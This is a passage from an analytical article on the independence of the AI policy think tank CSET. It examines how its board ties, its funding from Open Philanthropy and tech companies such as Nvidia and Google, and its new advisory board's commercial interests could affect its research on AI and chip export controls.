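The episode is mixed evidence of CSET's independence. Her seat on the board clearly didn't soften CSET's treatment of OpenAI. Her job in Washington may even have made her a more independent director, since she told 80,000 Hours that she was the only board member with strong professional roots outside the West Coast and so had less reason to fear what Silicon Valley thought of her. But Anthropic, which came out better in the paper, had close ties to CSET's main funder, Open Philanthropy. According to Politico, Moskovitz had invested in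 Anthropic, an Open Philanthropy program officer sat on its board, and Open Philanthropy's former chief executive was married to Anthropic's president. Open Philanthropy also had ties to OpenAI, including a $30 million grant in 2017. There is no evidence that any of these connections affected the paper.

### Corporate money and the advisory board

Many of CSET's corporate donors have products that its research could affect, unlike Open Philanthropy, which wanted officials to take certain dangers seriously but had no product to sell them. Nvidia sells the chips whose export CSET studies. Google and Microsoft develop AI models that Congress may regulate, and Leidos, Scale AI and Forterra sell to the military. CSET also lists between $200,000 and $499,999 in funding from the AI Safety Fund of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers.

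Most of these amounts are too small to give a company much leverage. Nvidia has given less than $15,000 in total. The industry's standard argument for selling chips to the United Arab Emirates is that China would otherwise supply them. In the same year as one of Nvidia's gifts, Toner told 80,000 Hours that this argument was "totally disconnected from the reality". CSET's researchers also kept arguing for limits on chip sales to China.

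Google.org's gift deserves more attention because it is worth at least $1 million. Project ATLAS maps scientific research and doesn't judge Google's products, so it offers few chances for favoritism. The greater risk is that staff who hope to renew the money will be more careful about criticizing Google in other work. Companies can also join the CSET Forum, a membership program for supporters who want to engage more deeply with CSET's experts. Members' questions could influence which topics CSET studies, much as officials' questions already do.

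No single company could close CSET by withdrawing its funding, as Open Philanthropy probably could have in 2020. But companies may share interests that a foundation doesn't have, such as looser rules or larger government purchases, and having more donors protects CSET's independence less when those donors want the same thing.

The advisory board that CSET created in October 2025 has a similar mix of government experience and commercial interests. Its six members, as CSET describes them, are:

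- Alan Estevez, the former head of export controls, who now advises the law firm Covington and other companies on subjects that include export-control policy
- Joel Meyer, who runs Anthropic's business with federal civilian agencies
- Michael Brown, a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit and now a partner at the investment firm Shield Capital
- Lauren Bedula, who leads the national-security technology practice at the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies
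- Sarah Sewall, a former State Department official and an executive at IQT, which invests in technology for national security
- Michael Howard, chief operating officer of Maryland's $73 billion state pension system.

These people can tell CSET what officials need and whether a proposal would work. Five of them also work in businesses or investment organizations affected by government technology policy. Meyer's position is the most delicate, because CSET studies Anthropic's models, the rules that would govern them and the chip controls that Anthropic supports. An adviser has much less power than a director, and CSET's policy leaves the research agenda to its staff. But its published conflict-of-interest rules are for employees. CSET could remove much of the doubt by stating publicly when advisory board members must step aside.
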